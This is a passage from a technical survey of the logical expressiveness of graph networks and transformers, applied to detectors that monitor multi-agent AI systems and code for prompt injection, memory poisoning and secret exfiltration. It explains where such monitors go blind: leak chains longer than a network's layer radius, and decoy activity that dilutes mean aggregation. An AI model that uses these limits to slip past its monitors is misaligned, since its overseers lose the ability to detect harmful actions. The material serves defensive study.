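Two-variable counting logic, or C², is first-order logic with only two variables, which a formula may reuse, and with quantifiers ∃≥k ("there are at least k nodes such that"). It contains graded modal logic and can also describe nodes that have no connection to the current one. For example,

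$$\exists^{\geq 3} y\, \big(\mathrm{Secret}(y) \wedge \neg E(x,y)\big)$$

is true of a function x if there are at least three secrets files that it does not read. To express such properties, a network needs a global readout, which gives comb an aggregate of all nodes' vectors as a third input in every layer. Barceló and colleagues showed that networks with readout can express everything in C². Whether they can express any other first-order properties remained open for five years.

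*Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) proves that these graph networks can express properties that C², first-order logic with two variables and counting, cannot. Its example is a strict linear order, such as a chain of command in which every agent can overrule all those below it. The usual definition includes transitivity (if a overrules b and b overrules c, then a overrules c), which takes three variables to state, and no C² formula is equivalent to that definition. A network can check for a linear order by counting, because a ranking is linear if exactly one agent in every pair can overrule the other and no two agents can overrule the same number of others.

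Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, obtained the same result as Hauke and Wałęga with ordinary sums and six layers, without unusual functions such as 10ⁿ. A graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n−1)/2 edges and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 two-step paths. For instance, three agents in a chain of command have one such path, while three who overrule each other in a circle have three. Funk and Kojelis also proved that the extra power disappears if the number of connections per node is bounded. The first-order properties that the networks can express are then exactly those of graded modal logic with an added operator for "at least k nodes in the whole graph".

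Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, limit the network instead of the graph. Their bounded networks count identical neighbours only up to some number k. Only finitely many vectors can then occur, on graphs of any size, so a finite formula can describe every case. Without a readout, these networks express exactly the properties that graded modal logic can define, and this result does not require assuming that the properties are first-order. To match C², the networks need a separate aggregation over each node's non-neighbours.

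### Sum, mean and maximum

A function's neighbours here are the functions it calls, and some of those are flagged. The three usual aggregations keep different information about them:

| Aggregation | 1 of 2 flagged | 2 of 4 flagged | 1 of 4 flagged | Logic for each fixed graph size | First-order properties, one network for all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | Graded modal logic | Graded modal logic |
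| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Ratio modal logic ("at least 30% of neighbours") | Alternation-free modal logic |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | Modal logic ("some neighbour") | Modal logic |

The logics come from *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025). If a different network can be used for each graph size, mean aggregation can express more than maximum and less than sum. If one network has to work for all sizes, mean can express the least of the three, provided that the combination function comb is continuous and the network classifies by applying a threshold to a score, as in most real networks.

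Averaging over neighbours can't reliably separate "all" from "nearly all" when there are many neighbours. For example, a network might need to compute whether a function calls some other function that calls only checked functions. With the mean, the first layer gives each callee the share of its own calls that go to checked functions. That share is 1 if all of them do and 1 − 1/n if one of n does not. A continuous function gives nearly equal outputs for these two values when n is large, so the next layer can't reliably pick out the callees that qualify. A maximum gives exactly 0 or 1 however many calls there are. The mean is therefore limited to alternation-free modal logic, whose formulas cannot mix "some neighbour" with "every neighbour". Averaging also gives almost all large random graphs the same output.

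In experiments, mean also tends to do worst, though the graphs tested are social and shopping networks, not records of agents. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) compares otherwise similar graph networks on datasets where a node's label can be predicted fairly well from its neighbours' labels. Average accuracy was 0.796 with sum, 0.783 with maximum and 0.534 with mean. On Amazon-Computers, a graph of products that people buy together, sum reached 0.829 while maximum and mean both fell to 0.373. So maximum is usually close to sum, but some graphs seem to require counting.

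Aggregation also affects whether an attacker can hide by adding things. With the mean, each clean contact the attacker adds reduces the weight of a flagged one. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) studies classifiers whose positive verdicts survive any addition of nodes, edges or labels. The properties they detect are exactly those that graded modal logic can state without "not", and networks with no negative weights can express all of them. If such a network aggregates with a maximum, it can only express properties that ask for "some neighbour", because a maximum cannot count. An attacker could not turn off an alarm based on any of these classifiers by adding decoy activity. But the alarm could never depend on something being absent, and many of the properties a monitor needs are about missing approvals or checks.

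### The radius limit

With L layers, a node's final vector depends only on nodes at most L steps away. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau make this precise by unfolding the graph around a node into a tree of all paths of length up to L. The network gives the same output on this tree as on the graph, even when the unfolding removes a cycle.

A network with four layers therefore cannot follow a call chain of ten steps. Suppose that function 0 reads a secrets file and function 10 either makes a network call or writes to a local log. After four layers, function 0's vector depends only on functions 0 to 4, so it is the same in both cases. Even if messages travel along edges in both directions, function 5's vector depends only on functions 1 to 9, which leaves out both ends.

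Pooling all nodes at the end does not solve the problem. Suppose a program has two chains of ten steps, one from a secrets file to a network call and the other from a settings file to a local log. A second program is the same except that the last functions of the two chains are swapped, so the secret goes to the log and the settings go to the network. Only the first program leaks the secret. But every neighbourhood of radius four occurs equally often in both programs, so the pooled vectors are identical after four layers. Adding a global readout to every layer does not help, because it aggregates the same vectors in both programs. Five layers with messages in both directions would distinguish these two programs, but for any fixed number of layers there is a longer pair of chains on which the network fails.

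Adding layers forces the network to compress more information into each vector. If each function calls three others, up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ten-step paths start from a single function, and one vector has to hold whatever matters about them. Luo and Virtema note that recursion, in which the network repeats a layer as often as the graph requires, makes reachability expressible. An ordinary graph search can also compute reachability without any training.

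Many learned vulnerability detectors read one function at a time, so their radius in the call graph is zero. Niklas Risse, Jing Liu and Marcel Böhme surveyed the field in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2025) and found that nine in ten papers framed the task this way. They also examined functions from the most popular datasets and found that, in almost all cases, deciding whether a function was vulnerable required knowing how the rest of the program used it. Classifiers could still score highly on these datasets, even with only word counts as input. High scores on single functions are therefore weak evidence that a detector can follow data through a repository.

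### What attention over all nodes adds

Graph transformers let every node attend to every other node, which removes the distance limit for some properties. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2025) analyses GPS networks, which combine this attention with ordinary message passing. If they compute with exact real numbers, the first-order properties they can express are those of graded modal logic extended with "somewhere in the graph there is a node such that". The node for a function that holds a secret can therefore encode that a network call exists, at any distance. But this does not establish whether a chain of calls leads from the function to that network call. The two programs with swapped endings contain the same vectors in every layer up to the fourth, so attention over all nodes gives the same results in both.

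Attention also changes what the network can count. A GPS network with exact numbers can check whether compromised agents outnumber clean ones, but not whether there are at least ten compromised agents. This is because two separate copies of a system with five compromised agents contain ten in total, but have the same attention averages as one copy. With floating-point numbers, rounding lets the network count up to a fixed limit, but it can no longer compare totals of unlimited size. Li and Cotterell's transformers depend on rounding in a similar way.

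Some graph transformers drop message passing and process the nodes as an unordered collection. Without position encodings, they receive no information about the edges.

### Graph detectors for groups of agents

After each round of conversation, *G-Safeguard* cuts the outgoing connections of the agents it flags. Its designers trained it on groups of eight agents, then applied it without retraining to groups of 20 to 80. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed *BlindGuard* to work without labelled attacks. For each agent, it combines the agent's own text embedding, an aggregate of its neighbours' embeddings and the mean over all agents into a vector. They train it on normal conversations and imitate attacks by adding random noise to some of the embeddings. An agent's anomaly score is higher when its vector is less similar, on average, to the other agents' vectors.

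Both teams measured the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers after three rounds of conversation:

| Detector | Agents | Share without the detector | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| G-Safeguard | 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| G-Safeguard | 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| G-Safeguard | 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| G-Safeguard | 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |
| BlindGuard | 20 | 29.5% | 5.6% |
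| BlindGuard | 50 | 20.9% | 3.8% |

The rows show that a graph detector can transfer to a group ten times larger than those it was trained on, but not which detector is better, because the two faced different attacks. These graphs also hardly test the radius limit. G-Safeguard generated graphs with at least a fifth of all possible connections. Even at a fifth, an agent in a group of 80 has about 16 neighbours, and two steps reach almost everyone.

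Transfer to a new kind of attack was much worse. Miao and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a compromised agent gets a higher score than a normal one (50% is chance). On attacks that plant false memories, G-Safeguard's AUC was 94–96% across four communication patterns. When they trained it only on prompt injection, in which the attacker tampers with an agent's instructions, its AUC on the same memory attacks fell to 60–64%. BlindGuard reached 73–79%, but the test setup helped it somewhat, because each test had exactly three compromised agents and the detector always flagged three.

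In an appendix to *BlindGuard*, Miao and colleagues removed the trained encoder and scored agents only by how much their raw text embeddings differed from those of the other agents, with no information about who talked to whom. On the memory attacks, this lowered the AUC by 1 to 5 points. On prompt injection, the drop was 7 to 20 points in three of the communication patterns, but in the fourth, where the connections were random, the raw embeddings did slightly better (78% against 75%). Much of the detection therefore comes from what individual agents write, which the theorems about graph structure do little to explain.

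*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph with a separate node for each agent in each round, so the spread of a malicious instruction appears as a path through time. A small graph network gives every node a risk score. A trained inspector agent starts from the highest-scoring nodes and explores the graph one node at a time, using the scores and records of the nodes in view to choose the next node or stop. The number of layers in the network therefore does not limit how far the inspector can trace an attack. With agents arranged in a chain and prompt injection on common-sense questions, the attack success rate was 52.0% without a defence, 26.7% with G-Safeguard and 16.0% with PropGuard.

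## Zero-one laws and convergence laws in logic

The theorems so far concern every possible input, so one hard pair of programs is enough to show that a network fails. Logicians also study typical inputs. They draw a graph or a sequence at random, let its size grow, and ask whether the probability that a given statement is true approaches a limit. For statements of first-order logic about graphs, the probability always approaches 0 or 1. For sequences, the limit exists but can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In logics that can count freely, the probability may have no limit, and the logic that bounds what realistic transformers can express is one of these.

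### The zero-one law for random graphs

Take n agents and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether the two exchange messages. Every graph on the n agents then has the same probability. The zero-one law is that for every first-order sentence φ,

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \Pr(\varphi \text{ is true of the random graph on } n \text{ nodes}) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Yuri Glebskii announced this result in Moscow in 1966 and published a proof with three of his students in 1969, according to *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023). Fagin (1976), in *Probabilities on Finite Models*, proved it independently and showed that the convergence is fast, with the distance from the limit eventually staying below θⁿ for some θ less than 1. The result also holds when the coin is biased, as long as the bias is the same for all n, and when the nodes have random labels such as "compromised".

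Fagin's proof uses extension axioms. The axiom for a given m is that, for any m nodes and any subset of them, there is another node linked to every node in the subset and to none of the rest. If m is 2 and the subset contains both nodes, this means that every two agents have a common neighbour.

For a given pair, each of the other n − 2 agents is a common neighbour with probability 1/4, so the pair has none with probability (3/4)ⁿ⁻². Adding this up over all pairs gives

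$$\Pr(\text{some pair has no common neighbour}) \le \binom{n}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{n-2}.$$

With 20 agents the right side is above 1 and tells us nothing. With 50 it is about 0.001, and with 100 about 3 in a billion. The number of pairs grows only with the square of n, while the chance that any one pair fails shrinks exponentially. The same argument works for all extension axioms on m nodes together, where the bound is

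$$\binom{n}{m}\, 2^m \left(1 - 2^{-m}\right)^{n-m}.$$

A game on two graphs extends the result from these axioms to all first-order sentences. In each round, a challenger picks a node in either graph, and a defender answers with a node in the other. The defender wins if, after K rounds, the chosen nodes have the same links among themselves in both graphs. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht proved that if the defender can always win, every sentence whose quantifiers are nested at most K deep has the same truth value in both graphs. The defender can always win when both graphs satisfy the extension axioms for up to K − 1 nodes, because there is always a node with the links the defender needs. Each such sentence therefore has the same truth value in all graphs that satisfy those axioms. Almost all large graphs satisfy them, so the sentence is either true of almost all large graphs or false of almost all.

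Sentences with more nested quantifiers require larger graphs before the law describes them well. For five nested quantifiers, the bound falls to about 0.0005 at 500 nodes. For ten, it takes about 50,000 nodes to reach 0.001. With 80 agents, the largest group in the *G-Safeguard* tests, the bound is tiny for three nested quantifiers but too large to be useful for four, so the law describes groups of that size only for very simple sentences.

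### Sparse graphs and named nodes

A fixed edge probability is also a poor model of code. In a program with 10,000 functions, a fair coin would link each function to about 5,000 others, whereas real functions call a handful. *Convergence Laws for Extensions of First-Order Logic with Averaging* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and Larrauri, 2025) collects the known results for sparser graphs. If the edge probability is c/n, so that a node has about c neighbours at any graph size, the probability of every first-order sentence still converges, but the limit need not be 0 or 1. For example, the expected number of triangles tends to c³/6, and the probability of at least one triangle tends to 1 − exp(−c³/6), which is about 74% when c = 2.

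Between these two cases, when the edge probability is n⁻ᵅ for some α between 0 and 1, the zero-one law holds if α is irrational, but the probabilities of some sentences do not converge if α is rational.

The law also depends on all nodes being interchangeable. Fagin's theorem excludes names for particular nodes because they can break the law. For example, if a coin toss decides whether each agent is compromised, and one agent is named "orchestrator", then "the orchestrator is compromised" has probability 1/2 for every n, rather than approaching 0 or 1.

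### Random transcripts

In a transcript, the order of events singles out the first one without any need for a name. Suppose each event is independently an a or a b with equal probability. The sentence

$$\exists x\, \big(a(x) \wedge \neg \exists y\, (y < x)\big)$$

means that the first event is an a. Its probability is 1/2 at every length, so first-order logic with order has no zero-one law on random words. Even the past-only fragment of LTL, which matches softmax transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding, can express this property. *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems* (2026) has a similar contrast for random models of programs. There, LTL obeys a zero-one law in general, but only a convergence law when the program has one fixed starting state, because the label of that state is a matter of chance.

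Several of the example properties have a limit of 0 or 1. If all event types are equally likely, a long random record almost certainly contains a reading of a secret directly followed by an upload, so the probabilities of "occurrence", "order" and "since" all tend to 1. *An Automata Theoretic Approach to the Zero-One Law for Regular Languages* (Sin'ya, 2015) gives an exact test for any property that a finite automaton can check. The limit is 0 or 1 exactly when the smallest automaton for the property has a state that it can reach from every other state and can never leave. The automaton for "since" has such a state, the alarm state. The automaton for "a secret is exposed at the end of the record" does not, because it can always move between clear and exposed, and the limit for that property is 1/2.

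*Convergence Laws for Random Words* (Lynch, 1993) proves that the probability that a random word satisfies a given first-order sentence with order converges to a limit as the word grows. The proof puts two words in the same class if they agree on every sentence with quantifiers nested at most K deep. There are finitely many classes, and a word's class after one more event depends only on its current class and that event. A growing random transcript therefore moves among the classes as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state.

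The probability of being in each class converges unless the chain is periodic, for example if it visits some classes only at even lengths. Lynch rules this out by using Ehrenfeucht's game to show that after the same event has occurred 2ᴷ − 1 times in a row, one more repetition leaves the word in the same class. From any class, the chain can therefore reach one where it may stay for a step, so it cannot be periodic.

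The proof rules out periodic behaviour like that of "the length is even", whose probability is 1 at even lengths and 0 at odd ones and so has no limit. Monadic second-order logic, which adds quantifiers over sets of positions, can express this property by stating that some set contains the first position and exactly one of every two neighbouring positions, but not the last position. Lynch proved a weaker law for this stronger logic. Under this law, the lengths split into finitely many evenly spaced sequences, here the even and the odd numbers, and the probability converges along each.

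Lynch's law also covers events that become rarer as records grow, which is a better model of sabotage. Suppose each event in a record of n events disables a firewall with probability 0.01/n, so that a record of any length contains 0.01 such events on average. As n grows, the probability that a record contains at least one tends to 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%.

### What a law rules out

A zero-one law proves that a logic cannot express a property if the property's probability has no limit, or has a limit other than 0 or 1. A convergence law proves this only for properties with no limit. In every other case, the law leaves open whether the logic can express the property. The examples here use fair coins for links, labels and events:

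| Property | Random input | Limit | First-order? | Does the law settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of agents is even | Graph | None | No | Yes |
| At least half of the agents are compromised | Graph | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Every agent can reach every other | Graph | 1 | No | No |
| Every two agents exchange messages | Graph | 0 | Yes | No |
| The length is even | Transcript | None | No | Yes |
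| The number of failed calls is even | Transcript | 1/2 | No | No |
| The first event is a failed call | Transcript | 1/2 | Yes | No |

The fourth row matters most for oversight because it shows that a monitor can detect a property even when its probability in the random model tends to 0. With only ten agents, the chance that every two of them exchange messages is 2⁻⁴⁵, yet a short first-order formula correctly determines whether they do on every graph.

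First-order logic cannot express that a graph is connected, but the zero-one law cannot prove this, because the probability that a dense random graph is connected tends to 1. In such a graph, almost any two nodes have a common neighbour, so each can reach the other in two steps. Kolaitis and Kopparty (2009), in *Random Graphs and the Parity Quantifier*, note that fixed-point logic, which adds recursion to first-order logic, can express connectedness and still obeys the zero-one law.

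The convergence law for words also does not prove that first-order logic cannot express whether the number of failed calls is even, since the law allows a limiting probability of 1/2. Proving this requires a different argument, for example one based on the circuit bound on AC0.

### Parity, majority and arithmetic

Counting up to a fixed number doesn't affect the zero-one law, because "at least three agents are compromised" is already a first-order statement. The law can fail when counts can grow without limit. Kolaitis and Kopparty add a parity quantifier, "for an odd number of nodes y", which can express that the number of agents is even. They prove that on random graphs with n nodes, the probability of each sentence still converges to one limit for even n and one for odd n. This weaker law fails if recursion is added as well.

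With majority quantifiers, the probability that a statement is true may not converge as the number of agents grows. In *Almost Everywhere Elimination of Probability Quantifiers*, Keisler and Lotfallah use two "at least half" quantifiers to state that some agent trusts exactly half of all agents. A fair coin flip decides whether x trusts y, for every x and y. With an odd number of agents, the statement is always false. With a large even number, each agent has only a small chance of trusting exactly half, but there are so many agents that at least one almost certainly does. The probability is already above 99.9% at 100 agents.

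The problem arises because the threshold exactly equals the typical share. In a large random system, an agent trusts close to half of the others, so tiny fluctuations decide whether "at least half" is true. "At least 60%" doesn't have this problem. Keisler and Lotfallah prove that the zero-one law still holds if no threshold in the formula equals one of these critical values.

Order causes a different kind of failure when the events are also randomly linked, as in a transcript with an edge wherever one step uses another's output. Compton, Henson and Shelah (1985), in *Nonconvergence, Undecidability, and Intractability in Asymptotic Problems*, construct a first-order sentence about such structures whose probability has no limit. Somewhere in a large enough structure, the random links encode the addition and multiplication tables for the numbers below some k. The sentence is true when the largest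 such k is even, so its probability swings between values near 0 and near 1 as the structures grow.

But these swings are extremely slow. The tables for k need 4k³ + k² links to take particular values, so they typically appear when n is around 2 to that power. That is about 69 billion events for k = 2 and about 10³⁵ for k = 3, so the absence of a limit would not be visible in any real transcript.

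In the majority logic that bounds transformers with logarithmic precision, a much simpler sentence breaks convergence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, define this logic with a constant n for the last position and with addition of positions, so it can express that the length is even:

$$\exists i\, (i + i = n).$$

Removing addition would not restore convergence. With only order and majority, we can still write that, for some position, at least half of all positions lie at or before it and at least half lie after it. This is true exactly when the length is even. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) also points out that a majority quantifier over pairs of positions can define addition.

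The logic that bounds these transformers therefore obeys neither a zero-one law nor a convergence law. This doesn't prove that the networks fail to converge, because the logic is only an upper bound on what they can express, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many of its sentences match no transformer. Weaker transformers that have no position encoding and use either fixed-precision softmax or unique hard attention express only first-order properties, so by Lynch's law the probability that one of them flags a random transcript always has a limit.

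A convergence proof for the stronger networks has to examine what they compute, and some networks do not converge. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer transformer whose token frequencies do not converge as it generates text. Averaging alone does not prevent convergence. Adam-Day and colleagues add averages to first-order logic and combine them with Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in their input. Every numerical value that this logic defines for a whole graph still converges on dense random graphs. A majority quantifier also depends on an average, but an arbitrarily small change in that average around one half can change whether the quantified statement is true.

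## Why averaging networks give the same output on almost all large random inputs

When a network averages over a large random graph or transcript, the law of large numbers makes every average close to its expected value. The network's output is therefore close to a constant that depends on the weights and on the random process that generated the input, but not on the particular input. Two papers from the University of Oxford prove this for graph networks, and the same argument covers a transformer that reads independent random tokens without position encodings.

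### The zero-one law for graph networks

In *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks*, Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan (2023) studied graph neural networks that give a yes-or-no verdict on a whole graph. In their model, each pair of nodes is linked with the same probability r at every graph size, and the nodes' feature vectors are drawn independently from one distribution. Under mild conditions, the probability of a "yes" tends to 0 or 1 as the graph grows. The probability that a first-order sentence is true of a random graph behaves the same way.

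The law covers three architectures. MeanGNN⁺ averages over each node's neighbours and adds an average over all nodes. Graph convolutional networks (GCNs) also average over neighbours but give less weight to those with many links. SumGNN⁺ sums the vectors instead of averaging them.

To see why averaging has this effect, suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a feature that is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and that r is 1/2. Each agent averages over about 500 neighbours, so its average typically lies within about 0.02 of 0.5. With 100,000 agents, the typical deviation is about 0.002. The probability that any one agent deviates noticeably shrinks exponentially with the size of the graph, so on a large graph all agents are close to the same value at once. Later layers then have only that common value to work with. In a GCN, the common vector after layer t is

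$$\mu_t = \sigma(W_t\,\mu_{t-1} + b_t),$$

where μ₀ is the mean feature vector, W and b are the layer's weights, and σ is its activation function. Nothing in this formula depends on which graph the network received.

For GCNs and MeanGNN⁺, the proof needs four conditions:

- The features are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution or rarer. All bounded features qualify.
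- The activation function is Lipschitz, as all the common ones are.
- The network averages the final node vectors to get a vector for the graph.
- The limit of that vector does not lie exactly on the boundary between "yes" and "no". The paper calls such a classifier non-splitting.

If the limit lay on the boundary, the small fluctuations that remain at every size would decide the verdict. This has probability zero when the weights are chosen at random.

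Sum networks need a different argument. A sum over neighbours grows in proportion to n, while its random fluctuations grow only with the square root of n. If the activation function is flat beyond some threshold in both directions, then as n grows, each component of the node vectors reaches one of the function's two extreme values, the same one at every node. The proof excludes weights for which the growing part of the sum cancels exactly, and it doesn't cover the ordinary ReLU activation, which has no upper limit.

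Adam-Day and colleagues tested ten networks of each type with random weights, at depths of one, two and three layers, on graphs with r = 1/2. Each GCN and mean network converged to a single classification by about 1,000 nodes. The sum networks needed larger graphs, but all of them converged by 100,000 nodes, the largest size tested. With normally distributed features, a few of the deeper GCNs had not converged even on the largest graphs. These graphs are much larger than the largest *G-Safeguard* test, which had 80 agents.

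The law holds for trained weights as well as random ones, but it constrains a network only on graphs above some size, which can be very large. The same paper proves a partial converse: a sum network that receives random node features can approximate any graph property that obeys the zero-one law at r = 1/2, with arbitrarily small error probability at every graph size. The network counts the nodes, computes the property for graphs up to some size N, and gives a constant answer for larger ones.

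### A language of weighted means

The 2023 proofs treat each architecture separately and require a constant link probability. *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about real-valued outputs, such as class probabilities. It defines a small formal language whose expressions, called terms, describe what a network computes.

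The simplest terms are constants and the features of a node. Larger terms come from applying a Lipschitz function to existing terms, or from taking a weighted mean over a node's neighbours or over all nodes:

$$\frac{\sum_y \tau(y)\, h(\pi(y))}{\sum_y h(\pi(y))}$$

Here τ(y) is the value to average at node y, and the function h turns another term, π(y), into a positive weight. The result is the ordinary mean if h is always 1, and softmax attention if the weight is the exponential of an attention score. Graph attention networks (GATs) use softmax attention over neighbours, and graph transformers use it over all nodes. The language can also express skip connections, global readouts and mixtures of different layers, and the paper extends it to GCNs.

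The language also allows random-walk encodings, which record the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node. These probabilities differ between a ring of six agents and two groups of three, but outputs still converge on large random graphs when the encodings are added.

The Lipschitz condition prevents small errors from becoming large ones. If an average is within 0.01 of its expected value, a Lipschitz function of that average is within a fixed multiple of 0.01 of the function's value at the expected value. A step function that returns 1 above one half and 0 otherwise lacks this property. The weight function h only has to be Lipschitz on bounded sets, as the exponential is. Because the features are bounded, the weights stay between two positive constants, so each node's share of a mean over all n nodes is at most a constant multiple of 1/n.

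The theorem is that every term that gives one value for the whole graph converges to a constant. For any margin, however small, the probability that the value lies within that margin of the constant tends to 1. The node features must be bounded, independent and identically distributed, and the graph may come from any of these models:

| Random graph model | How links form | Average links per node at 10,000 nodes in the experiments |
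|---|---|---|
| Dense | Link probability tends to a positive constant | About 1,000 |
| Root growth | Link probability K/nᵝ, with β between 0 and 1 | Not tested |
| Logarithmic growth | Link probability K log(n)/n | About 9 |
| Sparse | Link probability K/n | 0.02 |
| Barabási–Albert | Each new node links to m existing ones, with a preference for well-connected nodes | About 10 |
| Stochastic block model | Link probability depends on which communities the two nodes belong to | About 1,600 |

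The random process has to stay the same as the graph grows. In the paper's counterexample, the link probability is 1/2 when the number of nodes, n, is even and 1/n when it is odd. As n grows, the share of nodes without links tends to 0 for even n and to 1/e, or about 37%, for odd n. The language can express this share, so one of its terms has no limit in this case.

### How the proof differs for dense and sparse graphs

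In the first three models and the block model, a typical node's number of neighbours grows at least as fast as log n. Its neighbours are then a representative sample of the whole graph, so their average contains almost no information specific to that node.

The proof works from the innermost part of a term outwards. At each step, it replaces a weighted mean with a ratio of two expected values and shows that the result is close to the original for almost all nodes. In the Erdős–Rényi models, where every pair of nodes has the same link probability, this leaves a fixed Lipschitz function of each node's own features. Random-walk encodings drop out because a walk among so many neighbours rarely returns to its start. Hence the network can classify most nodes of such a graph only by their own features, and a detector meant to flag agents because of whom they talk to gets no usable information from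 the connections.

The argument is different for sparse graphs, because each node's neighbourhood stays small and differs from node to node. One function may call two others while another calls seven, and averages over so few neighbours do not converge. But the share of nodes with each kind of neighbourhood, such as exactly two neighbours, tends to a fixed number. So although a node's final vector depends on the shape and features of its surroundings, the average of these vectors over all nodes tends to a constant.

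Call graphs are sparse, so for code the theorem mainly restricts a network that produces one score for a whole codebase. A network that scores each function separately can still use the calls around that function.

### Convergence in the 2024 experiments

Adam-Day and colleagues ran mean networks, GATs and a graph transformer (GPS with random-walk encodings) on 100 random graphs at each graph size tested, up to 10,000 nodes. Each network had three layers and random weights, and assigned probabilities to five classes.

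The class probabilities converged for all three architectures. A given network converged to the same probabilities on the dense and logarithmic graphs, even though a typical node in a graph of 10,000 had about 1,000 links in the dense case and nine in the logarithmic case. This agrees with the proof, in which the features alone determine the limit once neighbourhoods are large. The limits on sparse graphs were different, but those graphs averaged 0.02 links per node, so about 98% of their nodes had no links. This makes them a poor test of behaviour on anything that resembles a call graph, and the Barabási–Albert graphs are a better one.

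Both attention-based architectures converged more slowly than mean networks, and their outputs varied more from graph to graph. The paper's explanation is that some nodes get weights near zero, so the average is effectively over fewer nodes.

The experimenters also tested real-world graphs from TIGER-Alaska, a dataset of geographic regions that other researchers had divided into graphs of about 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 90,000 nodes. They chose it because many standard datasets lack graphs of very different sizes. These graphs are planar, meaning they can be drawn without crossing links, which makes them unlike graphs from any of the random models. The outputs of five mean networks still became more alike as the graphs grew, but more slowly than on random graphs. Because the weights in all these experiments were random, the results do not show how quickly a trained detector's output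 would converge.

### Attention over independent random tokens

The weighted-mean theorem is about graphs, but its argument also applies to a transformer monitor. Suppose that a transcript consists of n independent tokens with the same distribution, and that the network has no position encodings. Let xⱼ be the vector of token j, s(q, xⱼ) the score that a position with vector q gives to token j, and V the matrix that produces the values to average. One attention head returns

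$$A_n(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,x_j)}\, V x_j}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s(q,x_j)}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by n changes nothing, but it makes each of them an average of independent terms. By the law of large numbers, each average tends to its expected value, so the output tends to

$$A(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(q,X)}\, V X\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(q,X)}\big]},$$

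where X is a random token. For example, suppose that every event is a failed or a successful call with equal probability. The head gives failed calls a score of ln 3 and successful ones a score of 0, and it averages a value that is 1 for failures and 0 for successes. A failed call then has three times the weight of a successful one, and the limit is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 3 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = 0.75.$$

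The output typically differs from 0.75 by about 0.04 in a transcript of 100 events and by about 0.004 in one of 10,000.

After the first layer, the vector at position i is close to T₁(xᵢ), where T₁ is a fixed function that combines the token's own vector with A(xᵢ). The n new vectors are therefore nearly independent and identically distributed, like the original tokens. The second layer again tends to a ratio of two expected values, with T₁(X) in place of X. Each layer multiplies the earlier errors by at most a constant, so for a fixed number of layers L, the vector at position i is close to a fixed function T_L(xᵢ) after the last layer.

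Masking later positions doesn't change the limit. The first few positions average over very few tokens, so their vectors remain random, but their share of the weight at later positions shrinks to zero.

If the monitor averages a function g of the final vectors, its score tends to the expected value of g(T_L(X)), which is a constant. If it instead applies g only to the last position's final vector, its score tends to g(T_L(xₙ)), which depends only on the last token. A language model that acts as a monitor usually receives the transcript followed by a fixed instruction to give a verdict. Its last token is always the same, so under these assumptions its score would also tend to a constant.

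The output can still contain information about the transcript when its limit is constant. In the example with failed calls, the output is above 0.75 exactly when more than half of the calls failed, so with a threshold of exactly 0.75 the layer computes the majority property at every length. The non-splitting condition excludes this case. The margin is tiny in a long transcript, since changing one success to a failure among 100,000 calls moves the output by less than 0.00001. With any other threshold, the verdict is the same on almost all long random transcripts.

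*Measure Neural Mappings* (Baptista, Calvello and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for complete transformers without position encodings, including multiple heads, skip connections, feedforward layers and layer normalisation. It also allows unbounded features, which the 2024 theorem excludes. Unbounded features can be a problem because the exponential in the softmax magnifies extreme values. If the exponential's expected value is infinite, a single token can dominate the average at any length. Sub-Gaussian tails, with some further conditions, prevent this. Much weaker conditions suffice if the network normalises its vectors before attention. Large language models usually normalise their vectors this way, so unbounded features are unlikely to prevent convergence in practice. For a pooled output, the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

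Convergence can still be slow when attention is selective. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an attention score 10 higher than the rest. Each of these tokens has about 22,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, so together they receive 96% of the attention. In a transcript of 119,000 tokens, the head is effectively averaging over only the 119 or so high-scoring tokens. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference between attention on n tokens and its limit shrinks like C/√n, but that C grows exponentially with the size of the vectors. As softmax attention approaches hard attention, convergence becomes only logarithmic in n. A trained monitor with sharply focused heads may therefore be far from its limit on any transcript it will read.

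### Sums, maxima and jumps

Adam-Day and colleagues name independent node features as the main limitation of their theorem and point out that sum aggregation makes the values diverge. Functions that jump, such as a test of whether one number exceeds another, also make them diverge.

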